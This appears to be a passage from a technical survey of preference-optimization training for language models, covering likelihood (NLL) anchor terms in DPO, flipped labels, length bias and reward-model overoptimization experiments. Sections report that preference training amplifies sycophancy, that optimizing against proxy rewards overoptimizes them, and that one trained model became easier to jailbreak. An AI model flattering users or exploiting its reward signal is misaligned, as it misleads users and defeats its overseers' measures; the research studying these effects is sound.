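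$$\mathcal{L}=\sigma(u_c)-\sigma(u_c-u_r),\qquad u=\beta\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}$$

Minimizing −σ(u_c − u_r) widens the gap between the two responses, as DPO does. Minimizing σ(u_c) makes the chosen response less likely, so it acts like an NLL term with a negative weight, which starts at −β/4 and shrinks toward zero as u_c moves away from zero. At the start, the gradients of the two terms cancel for the chosen response, so only the rejected one moves. If the rejected response has lost 20 nats at β = 0.1 and the chosen one has not moved, the push on the chosen response is −0.0145, against −0.0105 on the rejected one. The model then makes both responses less likely but still ranks them correctly.

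To test this, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on four datasets with the same 32,000 prompts. They measured accuracy on two versions of MixEval-Hard, a set of difficult questions with known answers. The table shows the change in accuracy on the first and second version, in percentage points, averaged over 18 checkpoints, one per epoch.

| Source of the chosen responses | Supervised training on the chosen responses | DPO | APO-zero | APO-down |
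|---|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback, mostly weaker models | −1.6 / +0.4 | −0.7 / +2.9 | −2.0 / +1.3 | +0.6 / +3.5 |
| The better of two samples from the model | −0.9 / +2.6 | +0.6 / +2.7 | 0.0 / +2.2 | +1.6 / +3.1 |
| GPT-4 Turbo's light revision of the model's answer | −0.9 / +0.9 | −1.7 / +2.8 | +2.9 / +4.4 | −5.2 / −3.6 |
| A stronger model's own answer | +0.5 / +2.7 | −6.9 / −4.4 | −2.7 / −12.0 | −12.5 / +0.2 |

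As the method predicts, APO-down did better with the weak chosen responses in UltraFeedback, and APO-zero did much better with the revised answers. For the model's own samples, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues recommend APO-zero because it had the best single checkpoint, but APO-down had the better mean on both versions. The best checkpoint's score is also biased, because it was chosen as the highest of 18 on the test benchmark.

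Supervised training uses only the NLL term, and it was the best of the methods only when the chosen responses came directly from a stronger model. On UltraFeedback, it lowered the length-controlled AlpacaEval 2.0 win rate by 22 points. Answers also grew by more than 12,000 characters on average, which suggests that the drop came from runaway generation as well as from imitating weak answers.

D'Oosterlinck and colleagues note that recipes with an added likelihood term push up the probability of the chosen response whatever its quality. They suggest choosing the variant for each pair, using a reward model to score the responses. One could likewise apply an NLL term only when the chosen response scores higher than a fresh sample from the model. This depends on the reward model scoring the chosen responses accurately, which is easier to check than its accuracy on arbitrary text.

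### Flipped labels

Even when the responses are good, some labels are wrong. Suppose annotators pick the worse of two responses 25% of the time, and consider the average push on each response at the start of training, when the margin is zero.

| | DPO, better response | DPO, worse response | NLL, better response | NLL, worse response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No flipped labels | +β/2 | −β/2 | +λ | 0 |
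| 25% flipped | +β/4 | −β/4 | +0.75λ | +0.25λ |

When a quarter of the labels are flipped, DPO's pushes on the same response partly cancel, so its average push halves but keeps the right sign. The NLL term only pushes likelihoods up, so its pushes cannot cancel, and a quarter of its weight goes to making the worse response more likely. The net push on the worse response is −(β/4)(1 − η). The NLL term therefore weakens the downward push by 1% at η = 0.01 and by a third at η = 0.33, and removes it at η = 1.

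The balance shifts further toward the NLL term as training proceeds. Averaged over labels, the DPO gradient reaches zero when the model's implied preference matches the label frequency of 75%, at a margin of ln 3 ≈ 1.1. The NLL term still raises the likelihood of both responses after that point.

*Provably Robust DPO* (2024) corrects DPO for flips at a known rate. With a flip rate ε, the corrected loss, as *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) states it, is

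$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{robust}}=\frac{(1-\epsilon)\,\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}(y_c,y_r)-\epsilon\,\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}(y_r,y_c)}{1-2\epsilon}$$

At ε = 0.25, the corrected loss is 1.5 times the ordinary loss minus 0.5 times the loss with the labels swapped, and it restores the average push of β/2. The same correction turns the NLL term into 1.5 times the NLL of the chosen response minus 0.5 times that of the rejected one. But this rewards the model without limit for making the rejected response less likely, which is the behaviour the term should restrain. A smaller λ is a safer correction. According to the guide, most real flip rates are between 5% and 20%, so 25% is a pessimistic example.

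DPO tolerates flipped labels fairly well in practice. In *Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* (2024), DPO beat PaLM 2-L in 83.0% of comparisons on a planning task when 10% of the labels were flipped, and in 79.6% when 30% were, against 47.7% for the supervised baseline. Geng and colleagues got a similar result without flipping labels deliberately. They always labelled the larger model's answer as preferred, which matched GPT-4o's judgement on 80.5% of pairs, and relabelling with GPT-4o changed the benchmark average only from 63.4 to 62.9. None of these runs had an NLL term.

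*Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models* (2024) finds that DPO is vulnerable to flipped preference labels, and *ROPO* (2024) proves that flips shift DPO's optimum. *ROPO* proposes a loss whose optimum depends only on which response in a pair is preferred more than half the time, so the optimum stays the same at any flip rate below 50%.

In some pairs, neither response is better. *PLC-DPO* (2026) argues for treating these uninformative pairs separately from flipped ones. If either response is equally likely to be labeled preferred, DPO's average push at zero margin is zero, but the NLL term still pushes up the likelihood of each response with an average weight of λ/2. This is harmful when both responses are poor, though harmless when both are good.

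*SP2DPO* (He, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) gives each preference pair its own β. Language models rate how large and how certain the difference between the two responses is, and β ranges from 0.03 for negligible differences to 0.3 for clear ones. This was competitive with a single tuned β and improved the length-controlled win rate on two of four models. Adding an NLL term with a fixed λ here would be a mistake. Since η = λ/β, the term would be ten times stronger, relative to the preference loss, on the pairs with the least reliable labels than on those with clear differences. Scaling λ with each pair's β keeps η fixed and avoids this.

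### Bias shared by the chosen responses

Random flips in the preference labels partly cancel over a dataset, but a consistent bias does not. If annotators like answers that agree with the user, or if the models that wrote the responses tend to flatter, the model will learn that bias from either loss. The effects differ, as in the bold-heading experiment, where supervised training copied the level of bold headings in the preferred responses and DPO exaggerated the difference between preferred and rejected responses.

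Sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user even when the user is wrong, seems to follow the same pattern. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) trained OLMo-3-7B-SFT on a public preference dataset. In the title, "contrastive preference optimization" refers to preference losses in general, not to Xu and colleagues' method. Supervised training on the chosen responses increased sycophancy less than half as much as DPO did, while six preference losses all increased it at least as much as DPO. Removing up to 60,000 examples that an attribution method had linked to the behaviour had little effect, so the bias is probably spread thinly over the data and hard to filter out of an anchor.

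*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) gives a reason for the exaggeration. When sycophantic answers are overrepresented among the responses with high learned reward, stronger optimization makes them more common. An NLL term opposes that growth once the model flatters more often than the anchor does, but it increases sycophancy while the model flatters less often. Supervised data can also be biased toward sycophancy. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) scores individual training sets for sycophancy, and some of its supervised sets score higher (up to +0.072) than the preference sets listed with them (−0.018 to +0.024).

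Sometimes neither the preference term nor the NLL term helps. Geng and colleagues' best model became easier to jailbreak, or trick into unsafe answers, and its average score for resisting such attacks fell from 90.1 to 74.7. The Qwen model that wrote the chosen responses scored 57.6 on the same tests, lower than both the trained model and the smaller Qwen model that wrote the rejected responses, which scored 71.1. Training the model to prefer the chosen responses over the rejected ones therefore pushes it in the wrong direction, and an NLL term on the chosen responses would add to the damage. A bias toward long answers causes further problems, which depend on how the loss treats length.

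### Why a small weight on mediocre data may still help

The argument against anchoring on weak responses holds only if the model would otherwise stay as good as it was. A model trained with plain DPO can drift into untested responses, which may be far worse than a mediocre chosen one. The model that wrote 81 headings had moved well outside anything in its training data. An NLL term on the three-heading answers would have pulled it back toward a sensible number, even though those answers had fewer headings than the model originally wrote.

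Xu and colleagues' results for translation from English support this more directly. Supervised training on the chosen translations slightly lowered the KIWI-XXL score, from 82.66 to 82.42, so they were no better as training targets than the model's own translations. Adding a likelihood term on them to DPO still gained 2.7 points over DPO alone.

In theory, a little imitation of a weaker model can even help. Geng and colleagues analyse a simple classifier, the student, which learns from the labels of two others, the teachers. A classifier's accuracy depends only on the angle between its parameters and the correct ones. The preference loss moves the student along the difference between the teachers' parameters, so the student improves if the better teacher's labels are preferred and the teachers' errors are not too similar to the student's.

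Their analysis omits the likelihood term, but its effect is easy to calculate. The NLL gradient moves the student toward the better teacher, apart from a component that rescales the student's parameters without changing its decisions. Suppose the student has 85.6% accuracy, the teacher has 74.7%, and their errors are unrelated (their parameters have cosines of 0.9 and 0.7 with the correct ones). Adding 0.3 of the teacher's parameters to the student's, with both scaled to unit length, raises accuracy to 86.9% because the unrelated errors partly average out. Adding them in full lowers it to 84.7%, and imitating the teacher completely lowers it to 74.7%.

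Language models trained on overlapping data probably share many errors, which would shrink or reverse this benefit. Still, the calculation shows that the 7.8 points lost by full supervised training on weak responses are a poor estimate of the harm from a small λ. Weak chosen responses are a modest risk with η near 0.01, the value favoured in Yuan and colleagues' sweep, but with η at 0.33 or above, the chosen responses should be at least as good as the model's own.

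## Effects on length and diversity

A likelihood term affects the quality of a model's answers. It also pulls their length toward that of the anchor responses and changes how widely the model spreads its probability over different answers.

### Why the term could widen or narrow the output

In theory, a likelihood term on the chosen responses should preserve variety. Suppose the reference policy gives a probability of one third to each of three acceptable answers to a prompt, with true rewards of 1.0, 0.9 and 0.8. The table compares the optimal policy under the KL-penalized objective with the distribution of chosen responses in a large set of pairs sampled from the reference policy. The last column shows the effective number of answers in use, which is the exponential of the entropy.

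| Distribution | Probabilities of the three answers | Effective number of answers |
|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 3.0 |
| Chosen responses | 0.35, 0.33, 0.32 | 3.0 |
| Optimal policy, β = 0.1 | 0.67, 0.24, 0.09 | 2.3 |
| Optimal policy, β = 0.01 | 1.00, 0.00, 0.00 | 1.0 |

With a small β, the preference objective trains the policy to almost always give the response with the higher reward, even when the difference is slight, which narrows its outputs. The chosen responses are almost as varied as the reference policy's samples, because a slightly worse answer still wins nearly half its comparisons. The NLL term counteracts the narrowing because it minimizes forward KL, which pushes the policy to cover all the chosen responses.

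A preference dataset usually has one chosen response per prompt, and the NLL on that prompt alone is lowest when the model gives the response a probability of 1. Suppose that in 1,000 similar prompts, half the chosen responses take one approach, 30% take a second and 20% take a third. A model that generalizes across the prompts learns to use all three approaches on each prompt, which gives an effective number of 2.8 approaches. A model that memorizes learns only one answer to each prompt, but its answers are just as varied across the whole set. Diversity within a prompt and diversity across prompts therefore have to be measured separately. Training for one epoch limits memorization, but in Cho and colleagues' 100-epoch run, the NLL term pushed the probability of the chosen responses toward 100%.

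Some evidence suggests that supervised training narrows output less than reinforcement learning does. *Understanding Likelihood Over-optimisation in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Shi, Land and colleagues, 2024) cites a finding by Kirk and others that RLHF generalizes better than SFT to unfamiliar prompts but produces much less diverse output. That comparison does not measure how much diversity SFT itself removes, and it does not involve a combined loss.

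### Likelihood, win rate and diversity in Command R

Shi and colleagues tested whether it helps to keep the chosen responses likely. They trained Cohere's Command R models with 7 and 35 billion parameters on UltraFeedback and on a proprietary set of over 100,000 pairs. They used DPO, IPO (a variant that aims for a fixed log-probability gap), and a hinge loss like SLiC-HF's, with six values of the main parameter for each. They measured quality by scoring answers to 433 prompts with a closed-source reward model and converting the difference from a competing model's score into a win probability.

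Win probability against GPT-3.5 Turbo was highest when the chosen responses had a middling likelihood. A quadratic curve fitted the results better than a straight line, with an error about 24% smaller for the 7-billion-parameter model and 26% smaller for the 35-billion-parameter one. The best checkpoints did not have both the highest likelihood for chosen responses and the lowest for rejected ones. Shi and colleagues call this likelihood over-optimization. Unlike overoptimization of a learned reward, it involves raising the likelihood of the chosen responses, or its margin over that of the rejected ones, too far.

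The study measured diversity in two ways. Across prompts, it counted the distinct sequences of one to five tokens in the model's answers, with a correction for length. Within a prompt, it measured the entropy of the ten most probable next tokens, which takes less computation than sampling many answers. Within each of the three losses, runs that gave the chosen responses a lower likelihood tended to produce a larger number of distinct sequences.

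Adding an NLL term to DPO did not change this relationship. Shi and colleagues tested three values of β with four anchor weights. The term had little effect on win probability where it hardly changed the likelihood of the chosen responses. Where it raised that likelihood, diversity fell as usual. On the 35-billion model, runs with similar likelihoods also had similar win probabilities and diversity throughout training. The term seems to mainly control likelihood, and it can raise it too far as well as keep it from falling too low. Shi and colleagues report learning curves but no table of scores, so their results do not show which weight is best.

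The experiment therefore does not support the idea that forward KL makes output more varied. It does not refute it either, because a count of distinct sequences includes nonsense as well as useful variety. Late in some DPO and IPO runs, the count kept rising while the win probability fell.

The entropy of the next token was a better warning sign. If the token from the chosen response has a probability of 0.9 and one alternative has 0.1, the entropy is 0.47 bits. As training lowers the chosen token's probability, entropy rises to 1 bit when the two are equal, then falls back to 0.47 bits when their probabilities have swapped. In the DPO and IPO runs, entropy and win probability often began to fall at the same point. With the hinge loss, entropy kept rising, but the ten most probable tokens lost probability to the rest of the vocabulary, which can make a model produce random text or switch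 languages.

Shi and colleagues suggest using these two signals to stop training early or to adapt the strength of the regularization, instead of fixing the NLL weight in advance as the developers of Llama 3.1 did. This is sensible because the DPO gradient fades while a fixed weight stays the same, but they did not test an adaptive version.

They suggest that lower likelihood leads to more diverse output, which generalizes better. The evidence for this is mostly correlational. Across their checkpoints, likelihood changes together with the training step, β and the choice of loss, any of which could affect quality on its own. The win probability also depends on a single reward model. The safer conclusion is that a rising chosen-response likelihood is not by itself a sign of improvement.

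On factual questions, models with higher likelihood scored better. Shi and colleagues tested recall on 3,610 questions from Natural Questions and 7,993 from TriviaQA, scoring each answer by its word overlap with a short reference, which heavily penalizes long answers. Asked where Dakar is on the world map, a high-likelihood model answered "Senegal" and scored 100%, while a correct two-sentence answer from a model with middling likelihood scored 8.7%. Length does not fully explain the trend, because a GPT-4o judge that assessed correctness found a similar one on Natural Questions. As in the comparisons of chat win rates with knowledge tests, the likelihood that suits factual recall may be too high for chat.

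*Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning* (Wang, Wang et al., 2026) offers a possible reason why more imitation might hurt generalization. The paper splits the DPO gradient into the part that raises the probability of the chosen response and the part that lowers the probability of the rejected one, and measures at each checkpoint whether each part moves the model toward the answers it would give at the end of training. On prompts like the training data, the chosen part contributed most of the movement toward the final answers. On prompts from a different dataset, the chosen part contributed more early in training, but later the rejected part moved the model toward its final answers and the chosen part moved it away.

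An NLL term strengthens the chosen part, and its relative influence is greatest late in training, when the chosen and rejected parts conflict. But the final answers in this method are whichever ones the model ends up with, and they may not be good. The analysis also covers plain DPO, and adding an NLL term would change the final answers.

### How a small length bias grows under DPO

People tend to prefer slightly longer answers, and DPO exaggerates this preference. Park, Rafailov and colleagues (2024), in *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, measured the length difference in two datasets. Chosen responses averaged 79.6 tokens and rejected ones 75.7 in Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless dialogues, and 37.9 and 35.2 in Reddit summaries. After DPO on these data, a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model wrote answers about twice as long on average, well outside the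 range of lengths in the data. Smaller values of β gave longer answers.

A calculation shows how such a small bias can have a large effect. It assumes that the pairs are sampled from the reference policy, that reward rises slightly with length, and that lengths are normally distributed. If chosen responses are on average g tokens longer than rejected ones, the optimal policy's answers are about g/β tokens longer than the reference policy's. For the Reddit summaries, g is 2.7, so at β = 0.1 the answers should grow by about 27 tokens, nearly doubling in length.

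The same calculation works with a summed NLL term on the chosen responses. If training could change only the length of the answers, the combined loss would be lowest when they have grown by approximately

$$\frac{g\,(1+\eta)}{\beta+2\eta}$$

where η is the anchor weight divided by β. Without the term, this is g/β. With a very large weight, it is g/2, the amount by which the chosen responses exceed the average response. The table gives the predicted growth in tokens for the Reddit data.

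| β | No NLL term | η = 0.01 | η = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5 | 5 | 4 |
| 0.1 | 27 | 23 | 10 |
| 0.05 | 54 | 39 | 12 |

The NLL term should therefore restrain length most when β is small. This prediction assumes that training reaches the minimum, which may not happen in a single epoch at a low learning rate. It also assumes that the chosen responses are about as long as what the model already writes. If they come from a more verbose model, the NLL term makes the answers longer.

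Park and colleagues also found that length bias appears mainly outside the training data. They treated β·log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) as DPO's implicit reward and measured how much of its variance length explained. Length explained little or none of the variance on the dataset's own responses, but 30% to 46% on answers sampled from the trained model. A developer who checks only the preference pairs would therefore miss the problem. An NLL term on the chosen responses constrains the overlong samples only indirectly.

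Their remedy subtracts α times the number of tokens from the reward, which adds α(|y_c| − |y_r|) to the DPO margin, where |y_c| and |y_r| are the lengths of the chosen and rejected responses. With α = 0.01, a pair whose chosen response is 100 tokens longer starts with a margin of 1, and its gradient weight falls from 0.50 to 0.27. If the chosen response is 100 tokens shorter, the weight rises to 0.73. The model therefore learns more from pairs in which the better answer is shorter.

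Regularized runs with a small β matched the average length of runs with β = 0.5. The regularized runs had higher win rates, by close to 20% on the dialogues and 15% on the summaries, although they had moved further from the reference policy. Raising β shortens answers but loses much of the improvement in quality.

The bias can also distort the choice of when to stop training. On the dialogues, plain DPO reached its highest win rate within the first 10% of an epoch, when its answers were already almost twice as long as the starting model's. With length regularization, the win rate kept improving over two epochs. Park and colleagues suggest that plain DPO quickly exploits the GPT-4 judge's bias toward long answers and then fails to learn subtler features.

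*Length Desensitization in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) reaches a similar conclusion with a different method. It argues that DPO's optimization is sensitive to length and changes how the loss computes likelihood to separate a preference for verbosity from other preferences. This shortened outputs by 10% to 40% while improving performance. Neither remedy raises the likelihood of the chosen responses, so a developer who mainly wants shorter answers does not need an NLL term.

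### Summed and per-token NLL

When the NLL is summed over tokens, longer chosen responses also have more influence on the likelihood term. A response of 400 tokens contributes four times as many log-probabilities as one of 100 tokens, so it supplies roughly 80% of their combined influence. Dividing each response's NLL by its length gives the two equal weight. Liu and colleagues say they averaged this way in their mathematics and coding runs to balance short and long responses. If the code instead averages over all the tokens in a batch, as standard cross-entropy functions do by default, each response again counts in proportion to its length.

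Minimizing the summed NLL does not make a model verbose. It is the ordinary likelihood, so its minimum reproduces the anchor's mix of lengths. The per-token form favours short answers, because dividing by the length n has the same effect as including each response 1/n times as often. If half the chosen responses to some type of prompt have 100 tokens and half have 400, a model that fits the summed loss writes 250 tokens on average. A model that fits the per-token loss writes 100-token responses 80% of the time and averages 160 tokens.

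In general, a model trained with the summed form learns the arithmetic mean length, and one trained with the per-token form learns the harmonic mean. Park and colleagues report a mean of 79.6 tokens and a standard deviation of 74.0 for the chosen dialogue responses. If the lengths are log-normally distributed, which fits the reported median of 57, the harmonic mean is about 43 tokens. A per-token term with a large weight could therefore cut the mean answer length to little more than half that of the anchor data. The effect would be much weaker with a small weight, and it would not appear on prompts whose responses the model had memorized.

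With the per-token form, the balance between the likelihood term and the preference loss also varies from pair to pair. With Yuan and colleagues' best weight of 0.03 and β = 0.01, η is 0.03 for a chosen response of 100 tokens and 0.0075 for one of 400. The shorter response therefore gets four times as much protection relative to the DPO gradient. This helps if short answers are the ones at risk, but it is an accidental effect of dividing by length.

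### What raw and length-controlled win rates suggest

AlpacaEval 2.0 gives indirect evidence about length because it reports both a raw win rate and a length-controlled one, which corrects for the judge's bias toward long answers. If a likelihood term raises the raw rate more than the length-controlled rate, the answers have probably become longer, and if it raises only the length-controlled rate, they have probably become shorter. Jang and colleagues' results on Mistral-7B-Instruct fit this pattern, with much longer answers, a large raw gain and a small length-controlled gain.

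The table shows the same reading for Liu and colleagues' two series, the Llama-3-8B sweep by Yuan and colleagues, and the Mistral-7B-Instruct runs from *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization*. All values are in percentage points.

| Comparison | Raw gain from the term | Length-controlled gain | Raw minus controlled, DPO | Raw minus controlled, with the term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues, beta series | +3.7 | +2.1 | −3.9 | −2.3 |
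| Liu and colleagues, gemma series | +0.2 | +0.2 | −1.7 | −1.7 |
| Yuan and colleagues | 0.0 | +1.8 | −2.4 | −4.2 |
| *Normalized Rewards*, Mistral | +0.2 | −3.6 | −5.6 | −1.8 |

The raw rate is below the controlled rate in every case, which suggests that all these models wrote shorter answers than the GPT-4 baseline. The likelihood term seems to have made answers longer in the beta series and on Mistral, shorter in the Llama sweep, and no different in the gemma series. The form of the loss may explain the first and third rows, since Liu and colleagues' published formula sums the NLL over tokens while Yuan and colleagues appear to average it, which favours short answers. But both weights were small, and the recipes differ in many other ways.

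Each row is weak evidence even for its own model, because most of the gains are within two standard errors of zero and every model comes from a single training run. Yuan and colleagues also chose their weight by its AlpacaEval score. If they used the length-controlled win rate, the best of their five runs would tend to show a gain on that rate and not on the raw one, even if the term had no effect. The gap between the two rates can also reflect formatting that tends to accompany length, such as lists and headings. Average token counts for each model would show whether the term changed response length, but Liu and colleagues and Yuan and colleagues report only scores in their results tables.

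The direct measurements of length are for supervised training alone, and they conflict. Rita and colleagues' supervised model closely matched the length of its demonstrations, while D'Oosterlinck and colleagues' supervised training on UltraFeedback made answers far longer. Supervised training on the chosen responses may not produce sensible lengths if the model fails to learn when to stop.

Shi and colleagues compared output length with the likelihood of the chosen responses across their checkpoints. The correlation was −0.11 for the 7-billion-parameter model and +0.20 for the 35-billion one, and neither was statistically significant. The p-values imply about 97 and 49 data points, so the 95% confidence intervals run from roughly −0.31 to 0.09 and from −0.09 to 0.45. Checkpoints from the same run are not independent, so the true intervals are wider. A moderate relationship between likelihood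 and length is still possible, but its direction may differ between models.

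## Tests against a known true reward

Judge models have biases, and length control removes only one of them. A synthetic experiment avoids this problem by fixing the true reward in advance, so researchers can see when training starts to make a model worse. This is the most direct way to test a likelihood term, which is supposed to delay that point. Most of the main studies of this kind do not include the term.

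### A large reward model in place of people

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, designed the set-up that later studies adapted.

1. A reward model with 6 billion parameters, which OpenAI had trained for InstructGPT, stands in for people. Its score is the gold reward.
2. The starting policy writes pairs of responses, and the gold model marks the higher-scoring one as preferred. This gave 100,000 comparisons, of which 10,000 served as a test set.
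3. Smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, learn from these labels. They are the proxies.
4. The policy trains against a proxy, and the gold model scores the results.

Gao and colleagues shifted the scores so that the starting policy averages zero, and scaled the gold reward to a standard deviation of one. They optimized with PPO and with best-of-n sampling, which draws n responses from the policy and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. Best-of-n needs no training, and its KL divergence from the starting policy is ln n − (n − 1)/n, or 5.9 nats for n = 1,000.

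With d as the square root of the KL divergence, these curves fit the gold reward:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d)=d\,(a-b\,d),\qquad R_{\mathrm{RL}}(d)=d\,(a-b\ln d)$$

The coefficients a and b depend on the method and the proxy, but b does not depend on the KL coefficient. On both curves the gold reward rises to a peak and then falls, returning to zero at four times the peak's KL divergence for best-of-n and e² ≈ 7.4 times for reinforcement learning. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and its predictions were accurate up to n = 60,000. For reinforcement learning, a is the same for all proxy sizes and b shrinks as the proxy grows, so a larger proxy moves the peak to a higher KL divergence.

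They attribute the shortfall to two effects. First, if the proxy equals the gold reward plus independent noise, choosing responses by the proxy partly selects for noise. With equal variances, half of any gain in the proxy score is a gain in the gold reward. This effect alone can't make the gold reward fall, because the gold reward would keep rising with the proxy score. The fall must come mainly from the second effect, which is that the proxy's scores stop tracking the gold reward on responses unlike its training data. A likelihood term could plausibly help with the second effect, because it pulls the model back toward text that exists in the data, but it doesn't remove the noise.

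### What the KL penalty does

Gao and colleagues also varied the KL coefficient in the PPO runs. The gold reward depended only on how far the policy had moved in KL divergence. A larger penalty made the run settle earlier on the same gold reward curve, much as stopping training early would. It also raised the proxy score at a given KL divergence without raising the gold score, which widened the gap between them. They caution that the result may be particularly sensitive to hyperparameters.

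KL divergence is also a poor measure for comparing methods. Reinforcement learning needed far more of it than best-of-n to reach the same gold reward. A policy can drift in ways that increase KL divergence without affecting the proxy or the gold reward, while a small, targeted change can alter its behaviour a lot.

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, repeated the experiment with open models. Their gold model had 7 billion parameters, the policy 1.4 billion and the proxies 7 million to 1.3 billion. In one version they flipped 25% of the labels, because human annotators disagree about that often.

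To reduce overoptimization, they trained five proxies that differed only in their random seeds, then combined the scores by taking either the lowest or the average minus a penalty for disagreement. With noisy labels and best-of-n, this improved the final gold reward by up to about 75% over a single proxy. With PPO, it reduced overoptimization, and adding a KL coefficient of 0.01 eliminated it without notably lowering the gold reward. A single proxy needed a coefficient of 0.2, which significantly lowered the gold reward.

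Neither study is evidence about the likelihood term, because no run in these comparisons uses one and it works differently from both a KL penalty and an ensemble.

### How much data supports how much optimization

Gao and colleagues found that proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance, and that more data gave higher gold rewards, but they found no clean formula for this. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. With M comparisons and a KL budget of K nats, the achievable gain in gold reward grows roughly as

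$$\sqrt{\min\{\log M,\;K\}}$$

In the formula, K reflects how far the policy may move, and log M reflects how good a response one can identify from the comparisons. The log appears because the best of many random draws improves only slowly as the number of draws grows. Optimizing beyond about log M nats risks exploiting the proxy.

They tested the dependence on M with a 70-billion-parameter gold model, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, and 600 to 300,000 comparisons. The formula explained 95% to 99% of the variation in the peak gold reward, although for the smallest proxy a plain log M fitted about as well. If the gain were exactly proportional to √log M, going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons would raise it by only 40%.

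This is relevant to the KL coefficient β in Regularized Preference Optimization, which the theorem of Liu and colleagues sets to 1/√N for N preference pairs. If rewards are normally distributed with standard deviation s, the optimal policy lies s²/(2β²) nats from the reference policy. Under the theorem, going from 7,000 to 60,000 pairs would therefore multiply this distance by 8.6. Under the formula of Aouad and colleagues, log M rises only from 8.9 to 11.0, a factor of 1.24. The theorem's bound and the scaling law concern different questions, but the gap is another reason not to take β or λ from the theorem.

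Aouad and colleagues reranked or reweighted a fixed pool of samples from the reference policy. They didn't train a policy, so their study couldn't test a likelihood term. They name policy training as a next step.

### Overoptimization in DPO and its relatives

DPO trains no separate reward model whose scores could be compared with a gold reward, so Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, plotted quality against KL divergence. They trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on about 92,000 pairs of Reddit summaries, after supervised fine-tuning on the same task. They compared DPO, IPO and SLiC at seven values of β each. They measured quality as the share of 256 test prompts on which GPT-4 preferred the model's summary to the one in the dataset. GPT-4 replaces the gold reward here, but it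 did not produce the training labels, so this test is looser than the others.

All three losses gave the same hump-shaped curve. The reinforcement-learning formula of Gao and colleagues fitted it well, and a quadratic in d fitted about equally well. The smallest model overoptimized almost immediately, while the 6.9-billion-parameter model trained with IPO showed little or no overoptimization.

Runs with a small β mostly did best after 25% of an epoch, then got worse as the KL divergence kept growing. That is about 23,000 pairs, or 180 training steps, and the learning rate warmed up over the first 150 steps. The exact peak is uncertain because Rafailov and colleagues evaluated only a few checkpoints per run. With 256 prompts, a win rate near 50% also has a standard error of 3 points.

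Among models of the same size, neither the training loss nor the model's accuracy in ranking preference pairs predicted the win rate. Liu and colleagues chose η by validation loss, which these results suggest is a weak guide to quality when choosing an anchor weight.

Rafailov and colleagues also measured how far the likelihood of the chosen responses had fallen on held-out data, which is essentially what an NLL term on those responses penalizes. As the likelihood fell, the win rate rose at first and then dropped. A weight large enough to stop the fall in likelihood would probably also stop the improvement, while a smaller one might keep the win rate near its peak. None of the runs had an NLL term, so they do not show whether one would raise the peak.

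### Which experiments include a likelihood term

| Study | Stand-in for true quality | What the study optimized | Likelihood term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | 6B reward model | Proxy reward, by PPO and best-of-n | None |
| Coste and colleagues | 7B reward model | Single proxies and ensembles, by PPO and best-of-n | None |
| Rafailov and colleagues | GPT-4 win rate | DPO, IPO and SLiC losses | None |
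| Aouad and colleagues | 70B reward model | Proxy reward, by reranking and reweighting samples | None |
| Fisch and colleagues | Reward model trained on human comparisons | DPO and reward distillation | Forward KL from the reference policy |

The SLiC runs are easy to misread. SLiC-HF has an NLL term on human-written summaries, but Rafailov and colleagues used only its ranking loss.

Of these five studies, only the one by Fisch and colleagues isolates a likelihood term. It compares DPO with pessimistic DPO, which anchors on the starting model. They tuned β separately on each length-biased dataset, so η could range from 0.0001 to 1 by the end of training. The best β was higher on the datasets where the longer summary won less often. Because λ followed the same schedule on every dataset, the likelihood term was weakest relative to the preference loss on those datasets. They were also the hardest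 datasets, since their length bias was the opposite of the oracle's.

They give no figure for the gain in oracle reward over plain DPO. The error bars in their plot are bootstrap intervals for the finite test sample, so they don't show how much the result would vary between training runs.

The comparison may also have hidden a benefit of the likelihood term. The runs lasted 10,000 steps of 16 pairs on 30,000 pairs, or more than five epochs, which is long enough for DPO to overoptimize. But Fisch and colleagues used a validation set to pick the model during training, so if plain DPO peaked early, they could take an early checkpoint. A term that mainly protects against training too long would then show little or no gain.

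The more common recipe, which adds an NLL term on the chosen responses, has been tested against a known reward only in examples small enough to solve by hand. In the example by Liu and colleagues, which has one correct label, the term raises the true reward from 0.5 to 1. Rafailov and colleagues give an example with contradictory labels, where a beats b once and b beats a once. The DPO loss is then lowest whenever a and b are equally likely, so (0.5, 0.5, 0) and (0, 0, 1) are both optimal. With the true rewards from the earlier example (1, 0.5 and 0), the first solution has an expected true reward of 0.75 and the second has 0. An NLL term on the chosen responses selects the first for any positive weight. The term can therefore rule out the worst solution even when the labels carry no information, but a language model may never come close to that solution.

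Shi and colleagues' experiment on Command R is the closest equivalent to such a test on full-size models, but the reward model that scored the answers had not labelled the training pairs. Rita and colleagues' demonstration-matched reward also addresses overoptimization but contains no likelihood term.

### What a gain in gold reward would prove

The gold reward is itself a model, and Gao and colleagues warn that their results may not transfer to real settings because reward models are substantially correlated with one another. Suppose the gold reward is human preference plus an error that the proxy shares, and the proxy adds noise of its own. If human preference has variance 1 and the error and noise each have variance 0.5, all independent and normally distributed, then responses that score 2 points above average on the proxy are on average 1.5 points above average on the gold reward but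 only 1 point above on human preference, so the experiment overstates the gain by half.

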